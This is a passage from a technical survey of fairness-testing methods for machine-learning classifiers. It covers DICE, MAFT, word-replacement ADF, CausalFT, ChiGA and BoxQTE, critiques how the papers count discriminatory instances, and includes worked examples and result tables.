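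NeuronFair had a larger lead on photographs. For gender in the bigger of two face-detection datasets, it found 10,578 instances, compared with 2,895 for EIDIG and 1,087 for ADF.

### Measuring how much sensitive information a decision uses

All the generators so far check whether two labels differ. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) introduced DICE, which measures how finely the model distinguishes between versions of one person.

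DICE runs the model on every combination of sensitive values and puts scores that differ by no more than a tolerance, 0.025 in the experiments, into the same group. If a person has m versions and their scores form k groups of sizes n₁, …, nₖ, two measures of discrimination are

Q∞ = log₂ k (min-entropy)

Q₁ = log₂ m − Σᵢ (nᵢ/m) log₂ nᵢ (Shannon entropy).

Both are in bits. If all versions of a person get about the same score, both measures are 0, because the score then contains no information about the sensitive features. Monjezi and colleagues give an example with two sexes, two races and four age groups, so that each person has 16 versions:

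| Sizes of the groups | Shannon entropy | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.875 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 16 groups of 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

A test that only checks whether any version gets a different outcome cannot distinguish the last three rows. The two measures differ on which of the middle rows is worse. Monjezi and colleagues use min-entropy to direct the search, arguing that the model's treatment of the person with five groups is more complex.

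More groups do not always mean more harm, though. Suppose a loan model approves everyone who scores above 0.5. A person whose versions score either 0.10 or 0.90 has two groups, or 1 bit, and the sensitive features decide whether they get the loan. Another person's versions score 0.60, 0.63, 0.66, 0.69 or 0.72, which makes five groups, or 2.3 bits, but they always get the loan. DICE considers the distance between groups only to break ties between people with the same number of groups.

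In the global phase, DICE tries to increase the number of groups. It picks two versions from the largest group, since that is the easiest to split, calculates their gradients, and changes features whose gradients have the same sign in both. When the number of groups or the distance between them grows, it starts a local search for ordinary discriminatory instances nearby. These measures give the search more feedback than a label, because a person's versions can go from three groups to four long before a decision changes.

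On the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive feature and 15 minutes for each generator, DICE found about 79,000 discriminatory instances, compared with 10,400 for Aequitas, 18,200 for ADF and 21,600 for NeuronFair. Over all datasets, DICE found between 2.3 and 27.1 times as many as these three. Its local phase had an average success rate of 78.2%, while none of the others exceeded 33%. DICE took longer to find its first instance, averaging 1.46 seconds compared with 0.03 for Aequitas. Monjezi and colleagues did not compare DICE with EIDIG.

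The measure also helps developers sort results. In an hour on the Adult model, DICE produced about 230,000 test cases, of which an average of only six reached the largest number of groups it found, few enough for a developer to read. DICE then looks for neurons that contribute to the problem by switching them on and off and measuring the effect. For Adult, the second layer was the most sensitive, as Zheng and colleagues also found in their network, and switching off one neuron there reduced the measure by 19.6%.

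### Estimating a gradient from outputs alone

ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE all need access to the network's internals. MAFT (Model-Agnostic Fairness Testing) follows the same procedure as EIDIG but replaces the exact gradient with an estimate. For each feature i, it calculates

g̃ᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where f is the predicted probability and x + h·eᵢ is the sample x with feature i raised by h. For example, the true gradient of x² at 2 is 4. With h = 0.001, the formula gives (2.001² − 2²) / 0.001 = 4.001.

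A smaller h reduces the error, but a very small h causes rounding problems because the two probabilities become almost identical and the computer stores only a limited number of digits. Wang and colleagues tried values of h from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10. MAFT did much worse than ADF at 10⁻⁶ and below. The results were stable above 10⁻⁵, except that the success rate fell at 10. They recommend h = 1, the smallest possible change in a feature coded with whole numbers.

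With h = 1, the estimated gradient can be far off. For the lender's applicant with income 3, savings 2 and group 0, the true gradient for income is 0.003, and the estimate is 0.0095. But the estimate has the right sign, and the global phase uses only signs. A step of 1 is also a change that the search can make, whereas the exact gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change. In the experiments, the cosine similarity between estimated and exact gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, averaged more than 0.8 on most of the benchmarks.

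Estimating the gradient of one sample with n features takes n + 1 predictions. MAFT puts the n changed samples into one batch, so a tester who runs the model locally notices little delay. Batching doesn't help an outside auditor who pays for each query. A pair takes 2(n + 1) queries, which is 26 for the 12-feature version of Adult that Wang and colleagues used and 276 for a medical dataset with 137 features.

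Wang and colleagues (2024) summarise MAFT's advantage over earlier black-box methods as about 14.69 times in effectiveness and 32.58 times in efficiency, but the two numbers come from different comparisons. MAFT found 14.69 times as many instances as Aequitas, though its speed was 28% lower. It was 32.58 times as fast as SG in a smaller experiment with 100 seeds and 100 local steps.

Compared with EIDIG, which has the exact gradients, MAFT found 5.58% more instances and was 15.91% slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. So a tester who can see probabilities loses very little by not having the network's internals, at least for the fully connected networks in these experiments. If the model returns only a label, Wang and colleagues suggest treating the label as a probability of 1. The estimated gradient is then zero unless a step changes the label.

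### Replacing words instead of numbers

The journal version of the ADF paper extends the method to text by replacing words, because text has no column for gender or race and a generator cannot raise a word by 1. Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not, using comments from Wikipedia and from a competition held by Jigsaw and Google. They compiled a word list for each of four sensitive features (country, ethnicity, race and religion). The country list has 160 entries.

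ADF first finds the replacement for the sensitive word that changes the output most, such as replacing "African" with "Latino" in one comment. It then picks another word for which the two samples' gradients differ greatly and replaces it, in both samples, with one of the ten most similar words. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the change from one word to another has a direction, and ADF chooses the replacement whose direction best matches the gradient. In the local phase, ADF replaces words that matter little, such as "many" with "several".

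Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of recurrent network, which read text word by word, on both datasets and all four features. Averaged over these 16 combinations, ADF found 2.68 times as many discriminatory comments as a generator that chose words and replacements at random. In the local phase, 91.7% of the distinct comments ADF produced were discriminatory, compared with 82.7% for the random generator, so most small edits to a discriminatory comment leave it discriminatory.

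As with tabular data, the larger gain was in the number of starting points. With country as the protected attribute in one of the Wikipedia models, ADF had 162 starting comments and the random generator had 60. Their final totals, 145,481 and 47,094, were in nearly the same ratio. Global searches that used the gradients of both samples in a pair found 18% to 22% more instances than ordinary adversarial attacks on one sample. Finding 5,000 instances took about 20 minutes on average, and random replacement was only slightly faster.

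The replacements do not always preserve the meaning. In the example, the other word ADF replaced was "Jews", and the ten candidates included "Christians", "Nazis" and "Muslims". The comparison is still valid because both samples contain the same replacement, but the text is no longer what the commenter wrote. Word lists also have gaps. Zhang and colleagues point out that "black" and "white" can be colours, and that gender also appears in pairs such as "actor" and "actress".

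### When gradients give little direction

A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for a random forest, which averages many trees. ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE cannot be used on such models. MAFT with h = 1 might get some direction from a forest, since a step of that size sometimes crosses a threshold, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on neural networks and expect it to work on models that are differentiable almost everywhere. SG and AFT avoid the problem because they use surrogate trees and never use a gradient.

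Neural networks can have flat regions too. If a network gives a label a probability close to 1, a small change in the input hardly affects that probability, and rounding can reduce the gradient to exactly zero. ADF's step is then 0 for every feature, so the search stays where it is until it runs out of iterations. In the local phase, ADF's formula would divide by zero. Zheng and colleagues cite vanishing gradients as one reason for starting from an inner layer.

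Even an accurate gradient applies only near the sample, but the smallest step in coded data may be large. Suppose the lender's bonus for group 1 is one point, so that only applicants with exactly 14 points before the bonus are discriminatory. ADF raises income and savings together, which adds 3 points, so it moves an applicant from 12 points to 15 and misses the discriminatory score of 14. Zhang and colleagues warn that large steps can miss discriminatory instances, especially in the local phase, and that small steps may never reach any in the global phase.

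Gradients are also hard to use with categorical features. If countries have arbitrary code numbers, the gradient for "country" depends on a meaningless order in which code 39 is slightly more of something than code 38. Giving each category its own column avoids the false order but produces many columns that are nearly all zero. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this is why NeuronFair did poorly on their version of COMPAS, which had 400 columns.

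Fairer models are harder to search for a related reason. When the sensitive feature has little influence, the two samples of a pair have nearly the same output and nearly the same gradient. The gradients still point toward the decision boundary, but both samples tend to cross it in the same step. The difference between their outputs, which is the only part of the signal that concerns discrimination, becomes nearly flat. Quan and colleagues report that NeuronFair needed 3,324 seconds to find 148 discriminatory instances in models repaired with the Faire method. They did not test whether weak gradients were the cause, and a repaired model may contain fewer instances to find.

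## Which non-sensitive features should be perturbed?

Most generators give every non-sensitive feature the same chance of changing. ADF and the fully directed version of Aequitas favour some features, based only on how changing a feature affects the output or the success of the search. Du and Chen argue that a generator should also account for how a feature relates to the sensitive one, because one non-sensitive feature often interacts with the sensitive feature far more strongly than the others do.

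Two features interact if the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. The invented lender's score has no interaction, since group 1 gets three extra points whatever the applicant's savings. If it gave those points only to applicants with savings of 5 or more, group and savings would interact, and a search that stayed at low savings would find no discrimination.

Du and Chen looked for interactions in trained neural networks using partial dependence plots, which show the average predicted probability for each combination of two features' values. In the Adult model, age interacted strongly with marital status, but in the plot of age against education, the probability varied mostly with education. In the German Credit model, age interacted strongly with different features, even though the two datasets have many features in common. A tester therefore has to find the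 relevant feature separately for each dataset and sensitive feature.

### How CausalFT chooses a feature

Du and Chen built CausalFT to do this. It is a wrapper around an existing generator, and it chooses the feature in four steps.

1. It takes the 70% of the records that trained the model and learns a causal graph from them. In such a graph, an arrow from one feature to another means that the first influences the second.
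2. It finds every path in the graph that leads from the sensitive feature to the label.
3. It keeps the non-sensitive features that the sensitive feature points to directly. In the path age → marital status → income, marital status qualifies.
4. It scores each of these features and selects the one with the highest score.

The graph comes from LiNGAM, which assumes that each feature is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, LiNGAM can use data to infer which of two linked features causes the other. If x causes y, subtracting x's contribution from y leaves a remainder that is independent of x, while doing the reverse usually leaves a remainder that still depends on y.

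The score for a sensitive feature fₛ and a non-sensitive feature fₙ is

c(fₛ, fₙ) = (θ / n²) Σ_α Σ_β |p(y | do(fₛ = α)) − p(y | do(fₙ = β))|.

Here θ is the strength of the arrow between the two features, α and β range over their values, and "do" means setting a feature to a value without changing its causes. Suppose the probability of a high income is 0.2 when age is set to young and 0.3 when it is set to old, and 0.1 when marital status is set to single and 0.5 when it is set to married. The four absolute differences between an age probability and a marital status probability are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.2. If θ is 1.5, the score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. CausalFT calculates the score on 100 random training records, repeats this 20 times and takes the median.

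The formula doesn't fit the observation behind it well. It compares the separate effects of the two features and never sets both at once, so it can't detect whether they interact.

The score also depends on a feature's units. For race in the Law School dataset, the score is 4.75 for the admission test result (LSAT), 2.29 for the next feature and 2.11 for the third. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so if the sum is a true average, θ must be at least 4.75. Unless CausalFT first brings all features to a common scale, dividing all LSAT results by ten would divide θ by ten, lower the score to 0.475 and put LSAT behind the other two features.

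### How the chosen feature changes the search

CausalFT treats the chosen feature almost as a second sensitive feature. Du and Chen illustrate this with age as the sensitive feature, in sixth place, and weekly working hours as the chosen one, in eighth place. An ordinary generator might start from this pair:

- {0, 3, 4, 6, 3, **25**, 8, 7, 1, 1, 2}
- {0, 3, 4, 6, 3, **11**, 8, 7, 1, 1, 2}

CausalFT may let the hours differ too:

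- {0, 3, 4, 6, 3, **25**, 8, **7**, 1, 1, 2}
- {0, 3, 4, 6, 3, **11**, 8, **1**, 1, 1, 2}

The generator then perturbs the other nine features and leaves age and hours alone:

- {1, 2, 3, 7, 5, **25**, 9, **7**, 2, 3, 4}
- {1, 2, 3, 7, 5, **11**, 9, **1**, 2, 3, 4}

If the model treats these two people differently, the reason could be their hours, so the pair does not meet the definition of discrimination by age. Du and Chen call the looser condition a relaxed definition and repair such pairs at the end. For each of the two samples, CausalFT searches the test data (the 30% of records not used for training) for a record that differs only in age and gets a different prediction. In the example, the first sample gets a partner aged 17 and the second a partner aged 13. If CausalFT finds no partner for a sample, the sample counts as a failure.

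One relaxed pair for the invented lender consists of an applicant from group 0 with income 5 and savings 1, who has 11 points, and an applicant from group 1 with income 5 and savings 4, who has 17. The lender refuses the first and approves the second. Moving the first applicant to group 1 gives them 14 points, and the lender still refuses them. But moving the second to group 0 also gives them 14 points, and the lender now refuses them, so the second applicant is a discriminatory instance. When the two samples in a relaxed pair get different decisions, at least one of them is discriminatory unless the chosen feature alone explains the difference.

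Relaxed pairs are still not a better source of discriminatory instances in general. If a tester draws the lender's applicants at random and lets savings differ within each pair, about 21% of the pairs get different decisions, and 73% of those contain a discriminatory instance. If income differs instead, 47% of the pairs get different decisions, but only 32% of those contain one. Either way, 15% of all pairs lead to a discriminatory instance, exactly the same share as for ordinary pairs, and the repair takes extra predictions. Any advantage therefore has to come from interactions, which this lender lacks, or from how a guided search uses the relaxed pairs.

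### Results with six generators

Du and Chen tested CausalFT on eight datasets with two or three sensitive features each, which gives 18 settings. The models were a logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks. The generators were ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, SG, ExpGA and BREAM, a black-box generator that trains a shadow model to imitate the tested one. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair rely on gradients or neurons, so Du and Chen adapted them to use coefficients in the logistic regression and feature importance in the random forest. They ran each experiment ten times and generated 10,000 unique samples per run.

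The experiments used three measures: the share of samples that were discriminatory instances (the IDI ratio), how far the groups were from statistical parity, and how far they were from equal opportunity. There were 18 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 1,296 cases in total, and CausalFT produced a statistically significant improvement in 1,209 of them (93%).

The next table shows the percentage of discriminatory samples for two settings with the five-layer network. Credit is a dataset of credit card customers, in which Du and Chen treat education as sensitive.

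| Generator | Adult, gender: alone | With CausalFT | Credit, education: alone | With CausalFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 27.2 | 28.4 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| EIDIG | 30.8 | 30.1 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| NeuronFair | 32.5 | 36.1 | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| SG | 22.6 | 24.8 | 20.4 | 24.6 |
| ExpGA | 26.7 | 24.9 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| BREAM | 25.0 | 26.6 | 21.1 | 24.5 |

On average, CausalFT added about 100 discriminatory instances per 10,000 samples for gender in Adult and about 310 for education in Credit. In Adult, it reduced EIDIG's count by 70 and ExpGA's by 180. EIDIG's share also fell from 33.3% to 31.6% on the six-layer network. These changes are modest compared with the differences between generators. Replacing SG with NeuronFair for gender in Adult adds 990 instances without any causal analysis.

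Du and Chen give 420 as the largest number of additional instances, but their results include bigger gains, such as the 640 more that SG found for race in the Crime dataset with the five-layer network. The Crime results need some caution, because the features that CausalFT chose there include the number of prior offences and a risk-score category. These are columns of COMPAS, while the dataset that Du and Chen cite describes communities.

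The 93% is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. First, it counts any statistically significant gain, however small, and the results varied so little between runs that small differences were usually significant. Second, two thirds of the cases use group measures calculated on artificial samples. A gap between groups in such samples depends on which people the generator produced, and equal opportunity requires correct labels, which artificial people lack.

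The logistic regression results are also strangely uniform. For age in German Credit, 16 of the 18 values rose by 13% to 14%, and the other two fell by exactly 0.001. For age in Adult, 17 rose by 7% to 9%, and one fell by 0.001. Six generators that search differently would rarely improve by nearly the same proportion on three different measures, so these experiments are worth repeating before anyone relies on them.

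CausalFT adds little running time. Its causal analysis took between 8 and 78 seconds, and generation slowed down because a search that can change fewer features produces more duplicates. Including the analysis, the largest total increase was about 270 seconds, for SG on the Law School dataset, which has the smallest input space of the eight. Du and Chen estimate that connecting CausalFT to a new generator takes 50 to 100 lines of code and less than two hours.

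### What relaxation and repair contribute

To study the two mechanisms, Du and Chen counted the pairs each version generated. For gender in Adult with the five-layer network, the plain generators produced 2,615 pairs on average and CausalFT produced 4,314. Of these, 649 were invalid under the true definition, and CausalFT repaired 476. Across all settings, it repaired about 81% of the invalid pairs. Du and Chen report that about 24% of pairs were invalid, but their own figures range from 13% to 23%.

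These counts do not measure how much either mechanism adds to the number of discriminatory instances. In the Adult example, the number of pairs rose by 65%, while the average number of instances rose by less than 4%. Switching off relaxation or repair and reporting the IDI ratio each time would be a more useful comparison.

The counts also conflict with Du and Chen's rule that one sample in every pair must come from the test data. COMPAS has 6,172 records, so about 1,852 are test data. Each has only one partner of the other gender, which limits the number of valid pairs to about 1,852. Yet the plain generators average 3,073 pairs for gender in COMPAS with the five-layer network. Either the experiments applied the rule more loosely or the counts include something else.

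If the rule held strictly, testers would not need a search. They could flip the sensitive feature in every test record and find every permitted pair, which for gender in Adult takes about 27,000 predictions. Du and Chen's example of a hard case would not need a search either. CausalFT first pairs a separated man with a married woman, then repairs the pair by finding a married man in the test data who matches the woman in everything except gender. They report that no other method they compared found this case, but flipping the gender in the married man's record would have revealed it immediately.

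### Does the causal graph have to be correct?

In the graph that CausalFT learned for Adult, age points to marital status, and marital status points to gender. Marrying doesn't change a person's gender, so the second arrow cannot be causal. It probably reflects an association in the survey data, such as married men outnumbering married women.

*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) reverses this causal direction in its network for the same Adult data, where gender influences income through marital status. The direct effect of gender is 0.025, below the paper's discrimination threshold of 0.05, and the indirect effect through marital status is 0.175.

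The disagreement extends well beyond one arrow. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) applied several discovery methods to Adult and counted the paths from age, gender and race to income:

| Method | Direct paths | Indirect paths | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 | 32 | 0.386 |
| GES | 2 | 5 | 0.214 |
| Asking a language model about each pair of features | 3 | 401 | 0.389 |
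| The paper's own method | 1 | not given here | 0.008 |

The total effect of the sensitive features therefore varies about fifty-fold with the method. *Causal Humility* (2026) found that an explanation of unfairness on Adult can appear, disappear or stay unresolved depending on the discovery procedure. One reason is that several causal graphs often fit the same data equally well, as *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found with three standard algorithms on Adult.

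To produce a single graph, LiNGAM assumes linear relationships, which is doubtful for categories coded as numbers. In Du and Chen's coding, "separated" is 3 and "married" is 4, and a different order could change the strength of every arrow to or from marital status. Du and Chen found LiNGAM more stable than PC and GES, though a stable method can still return the same wrong arrow every time. When they resampled the data 1,000 times, LiNGAM's graphs differed from one another by 1.6 arrows on average, compared with 2.1 for PC and 2.6 for GES.

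A wrong graph matters less here than in a causal study because CausalFT uses the graph only to pick one feature. Two graphs that differ in most of their arrows can still lead to the same choice, and a poor choice, like an inaccurate surrogate, only wastes attempts.

The choice itself does seem to matter. Du and Chen compared CausalFT with FairRF, a method from *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (2021). FairRF was designed to train fairer models when the sensitive feature is unknown, using features that correlate with it. Du and Chen borrowed only its ranking of features and kept the rest of CausalFT the same. These are some of the choices:

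| Dataset and sensitive feature | CausalFT | FairRF |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | Relationship | Class of work |
| Adult, race | Native country | Education |
| Adult, age | Marital status | Marital status |
| Law School, gender | LSAT | Decile1b |
| German Credit, age | Existing credits | Duration |

The two methods chose the same feature in six of the 18 settings, so 432 cases were ties. CausalFT did significantly better in 831 cases, which is 64% of all cases and 96% of the 864 that were not ties.

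For gender in Adult, the six-layer network gave these percentages of discriminatory samples:

| Generator | Alone | With class of work (FairRF) | With relationship (CausalFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 29.1 | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| EIDIG | 33.3 | 28.3 | 31.6 |
| NeuronFair | 35.1 | 33.9 | 36.5 |
| SG | 24.1 | 22.2 | 26.2 |
| ExpGA | 26.6 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| BREAM | 27.0 | 26.3 | 28.4 |

Five of the six generators did worse with FairRF's feature than they did alone. Relaxation and repair are therefore not enough to produce a gain, at least in this setting.

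The feature does not necessarily have to come from a causal analysis. In Adult, "relationship" is closely tied to gender because its values include husband and wife, so a simple measure of association might well have selected it. FairRF is not such a measure, because it multiplies each correlation by a weight it learns while training a classifier. Du and Chen did not test unweighted correlation or a randomly chosen feature, so it is hard to credit the gain to causality. A tester could also measure interactions in the model directly, as Du and Chen did with their plots, and skip the graph.

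### Weighting features by their importance to the model

Other generators use feature importance without a causal graph. ExpGA (Fan et al.) and FIPSER (Chen et al.) use feature importance only to choose seeds.

*ChiGA* uses feature importance in the mutation itself. It ranks the features once with a chi-squared test, which compares how often each outcome occurs with how often it would occur if the feature and the prediction were unrelated. Suppose a model approves 40 of 50 applicants with high incomes and 10 of 50 with low incomes. If income and approval were unrelated, each group would have 25 approvals and 25 refusals. All four actual counts differ from 25 by 15, so the statistic is 4 × 15²/25 = 36. For a feature with 27 approvals in one group and 23 in the other, the statistic is only 0.64.

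The genetic algorithm then mutates high-ranking features in samples that are already discriminatory to refine the search. In the other samples, it mutates low-ranking features to explore new regions. The ranking measures only how each feature relates to the prediction, so it is the same whether the tester is looking for discrimination by age, gender or race. CausalFT, by contrast, picks a different feature for each of these three sensitive attributes in the Adult dataset.

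For discriminatory samples, ChiGA favours changing the features that matter most to the prediction, whereas ADF prefers those that matter least. ADF's approach works better for the invented lender. Income matters more than savings to the lender's decision, so ChiGA would favour changing a discriminatory applicant's income. The applicant remains discriminatory 7% of the time after a random change to income, compared with 19% after a random change to savings. For applicants who are not yet discriminatory, ChiGA would favour changing savings, although changing income makes them discriminatory slightly more often (16% against 14%). A real model may behave differently, and selection by fitness can make up for many failed mutations. Still, a feature's importance to the prediction does not by itself determine whether changing it will help the search.

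## What does the number of unique instances measure?

Researchers usually compare test generators by the number of unique discriminatory instances each one finds. They report this number as a raw count, as an IDI ratio (unique discriminatory instances divided by all unique samples generated) or as a number of instances per second. The ratio measures how often an attempt succeeds, and the rate per second also reflects how long each attempt takes.

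These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. When Udeshi and colleagues replaced random sampling with the fully directed version of Aequitas, the share of discriminatory samples for the fair SVM rose 20-fold, but the time needed to find 10,000 instances fell only to a seventh. For the neural network, the share rose eightfold and the time fell to a thirtieth. Guidance therefore helped most with the fair SVM when judged by the share, but with the neural network when judged by time.

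### How counting conventions change the result

The invented lender's decision depends on the applicant's group for 15 of the 100 combinations of income and savings. A tester who counts pairs reports 15 instances, while one who counts both members of each pair reports 30. Du and Chen count both members in CausalFT. Aequitas stores only the sample it has just perturbed, without its partner.

The choice also affects the ratio if the two counts use different units. Dividing 15 pairs by 100 pairs gives 15%, as does dividing 30 instances by 200 inputs. But dividing 15 pairs by 200 inputs gives 7.5%, and dividing 30 instances by 100 pairs gives 30%.

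The possible counts differ more when the sensitive feature has more values. Suppose a model approves a person at four of nine ages and refuses them at the other five. All nine versions of the person are discriminatory instances, because each has a partner with a different result. They form 20 pairs with different decisions but share a single combination of non-sensitive features, so the count could be 9, 20 or 1.

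Duplicates matter most when the input space is small or the generator keeps returning to the same region. A thousand random draws from the lender's 200 inputs hit a discriminatory one about 150 times, but at most 30 of those hits can be distinct. Counting every hit would make a generator appear about five times as productive as counting only the distinct ones.

The number of unique instances also depends on the stopping rule. The experiments with CausalFT limited the number of unique samples, those with ExpGA limited the time, and those with GRFT limited the seeds and local steps. A limit on samples favours a generator that chooses each sample well, even if it is slow. A time limit favours one that takes fast steps. A limit on seeds favours one that gets many starting instances from each seed, which helps explain GRFT's high counts.

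### Why a guided count is not the share of discriminatory inputs

A guided generator makes most of its attempts where its search predicts success, so its ratio is usually much higher than the share of all inputs that are discriminatory. For the lender, 15% of all inputs are discriminatory, but about half of a local search's steps inside the discriminatory band succeed.

In a large input space, the number of unique instances found can be almost independent of the share of inputs that are discriminatory. If one model discriminates on 1% of Adult's 4.81 × 10⁹ possible inputs and another on 0.1%, they have about 48 million and 4.8 million discriminatory inputs respectively. With 10,000 samples, a generator that found a new discriminatory input every time would report 10,000 instances for both models, even though the first discriminates ten times as often.

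Uniform random sampling estimates the share of inputs that are discriminatory. Udeshi and colleagues draw many batches of inputs uniformly, record the percentage of discriminatory inputs in each batch, and average the percentages. In an example with 1,000 inputs per batch, the average settled after about 400 batches. The next table compares their estimates for gender with the results of the guided search on the same six classifiers.

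| Classifier | Estimated share of all inputs (%) | Share of samples from fully directed Aequitas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.84 | 35.0 |
| Ensemble | 7.73 | 37.9 |
| Fair SVM | 3.86 | 70.3 |
| Decision tree | 0.48 | 6.7 |
| Neural network | 0.39 | 2.9 |
| SVM | 0.33 | 1.2 |

The guided search ranks the top three in reverse order. By its ratio, the fair SVM looks twice as discriminatory as the random forest, but the fair SVM has fewer than half as many discriminatory inputs. Those inputs probably lie close together, so a local search can stay among them.

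A guided count therefore depends on the generator, the budget and the model. Readers can use counts to compare how well two generators find instances in the same model with the same budget, but not to determine which of two models is fairer.

### How training conditions affect the count

A ranking of generators may not hold for other models. In *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen (2024) reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing and found that 41 made a fixed assumption about how the model was trained. Most assumed that developers had tuned the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers) and had removed bias from the training data.

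Du and Chen tested what happens otherwise. They ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on neural networks for 12 datasets and changed one condition at a time:

- They replaced the tuned hyperparameters with randomly chosen ones.
- They introduced selection bias by changing how the sensitive groups were represented under each label.
- They introduced label bias by changing the share of favourable labels in the sensitive groups.

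Each condition had ten settings, and Du and Chen repeated every experiment 30 times with a budget of 1,000. They ranked the results by IDI ratio and compared them with an ideal baseline that had tuned hyperparameters and unbiased data. The generators did better than the baseline in 22 of 36 combinations of dataset and generator with selection bias, in 23 with label bias, and in only 15 with untuned hyperparameters.

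The ranking of the generators could also change. On German Credit, EIDIG had the best average rank under ideal conditions, at 2.2, compared with 2.6 for ADF and 2.8 for Aequitas. With label bias, EIDIG fell to 2.8, while ADF and Aequitas both improved to 2.2. Moving from one setting to another within a condition also changed the IDI ratio significantly for every dataset and generator.

Du and Chen interpret the results as showing that biased data makes the generators more effective. They found that bias made the search landscape smoother, so that neighbouring samples had more similar scores, and gave the search stronger guidance. But their landscape analysis measured neuron activity rather than discrimination. A simpler explanation is that biased data produces a more discriminatory model, which gives any generator more discriminatory instances to find. The IDI ratio cannot distinguish between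 these two explanations. Estimating the discriminatory share for each network by uniform sampling would have helped.

### Near-duplicates, variety and severity

Two instances count as unique if they differ in any feature, even one irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the lender's form also records the last digit of the applicant's phone number, which the lender ignores. Every discriminatory input then exists in ten versions, so the number of discriminatory inputs rises from 30 to 300, while their share stays at 15%. Generators such as ADF that favour features with little effect on the output would collect many of these versions.

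The count would be more informative alongside a measure of variety. The average distance between instances is one option, but it depends on how the tester codes the features. On the lender's form, two applicants whose phone numbers end in 0 and 9 would be far apart even if they matched on everything relevant to the decision.

Another option is to measure the network's internal activity, which an irrelevant digit should change very little. Neuron coverage measures how many neurons a set of tests activates, and surprise adequacy measures how unusual the network's internal response to a test is. Du and Chen compared such measures with the IDI ratio. Basic neuron coverage and both versions of surprise adequacy generally rose with the ratio, but two measures of extreme neuron activations tended to fall as it rose. So a test set can look more thorough by one of these measures and still contain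 fewer discriminatory instances.

The search method also affects how varied the instances are. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of solver, programs that look for values satisfying a set of conditions. One often returned instances from almost the same region, while the other returned instances from different regions, often near the boundary between discriminatory and safe inputs. The same number of unique instances would therefore provide quite different amounts of information depending on the solver.

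Akash and colleagues also argue that instances differ in severity. Their tool, HyFair, measures severity much as DICE does. It groups the scores of the different versions of a person into intervals of 0.05. The number of groups, k, can range from 1 to 20.

HyFair first uses a solver to find one discriminatory instance. It then tries to increase k by simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse sample to avoid getting stuck. If the search stops improving, HyFair uses the solver to find a new starting point. In four hours on one Adult model, it found 2,245 instances on average, of which only 3.8 reached the maximum of 19 groups.

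Two models can also have very different counts but similar severity. HyFair found 2,072 instances in one Adult model and 18 in another, but the largest k averaged 16.9 in the first and 16.5 in the second, so the second model treated some people almost as inconsistently as the first did. As with DICE, however, a large k does not always mean a different decision.

### Mapping the discriminatory regions of tree ensembles

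For some models, a tester can calculate the discriminatory share exactly. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) introduced BoxQTE for models that combine the outputs of many decision trees.

Like AFT, BoxQTE uses the boxes of feature values defined by paths through decision trees. It takes them from the model's own trees instead of trees that approximate the model, so its regions are exact. An input follows one path in every tree, and the boxes for those paths overlap in a smaller box where all inputs get the same output. BoxQTE looks for two of these smaller boxes that have different predictions and that a person could move between by changing only their sensitive features. It searches with an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. BoxQTE then adds up the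 sizes of the discriminatory regions, counting any overlap only once.

If BoxQTE runs out of time, it can still give upper and lower limits on the share of inputs that are discriminatory. Suppose it has checked boxes that cover 80% of the input space and found that 1% of the whole input space is discriminatory. The true share is then between 1% and 21%, because the unchecked 20% could be entirely fair or entirely discriminatory.

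Zhao and colleagues tested ensembles of 50 shallow trees on ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. After mapping the regions, BoxQTE drew a million random inputs from them and reported the unique ones. This took 50 seconds on average, while the other generators each ran for an hour. BoxQTE reported 12.2 times as many instances as AFT on average and 63 times as many as ExpGA.

In three of the ten cases, BoxQTE proved in under a tenth of a second that there were no discriminatory inputs, presumably because the trees never used the sensitive feature. These are the results for the other seven:

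| Dataset and feature | Discriminatory share (%) | BoxQTE | AFT | ExpGA | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 8.17 | 1,000,000 | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 |
| COMPAS, race | 2.85 | 31,658 | 15,754 | 105 | 1,140 |
| German Credit, gender | 2.19 | 999,997 | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.46 | 8,118 | 3,793 | 319 | 1,678 |
| Adult, age | 0.36 | 1,000,000 | 94,328 | 6,801 | 91 |
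| Law School, race | 0.09 | 999,999 | 0 | 18,481 | 75 |
| German Credit, age | 0.04 | 999,987 | 66 | 1,930 | 12 |

(Zhao and colleagues call the sensitive feature "age" in one table and "race" in another for both COMPAS and Law School. Race matches their description of the datasets.)

BoxQTE's count is 1,000,000 for both Bank and Adult because Zhao and colleagues chose to draw that many samples, even though the Bank model discriminates on a share of inputs 23 times as large as the Adult model does. Drawing them took less than five seconds, so with under a minute of extra sampling they could have drawn ten million and reported about 120 times as many instances as AFT. BoxQTE's main achievement is the exact share in the second column, which the other generators do not provide.

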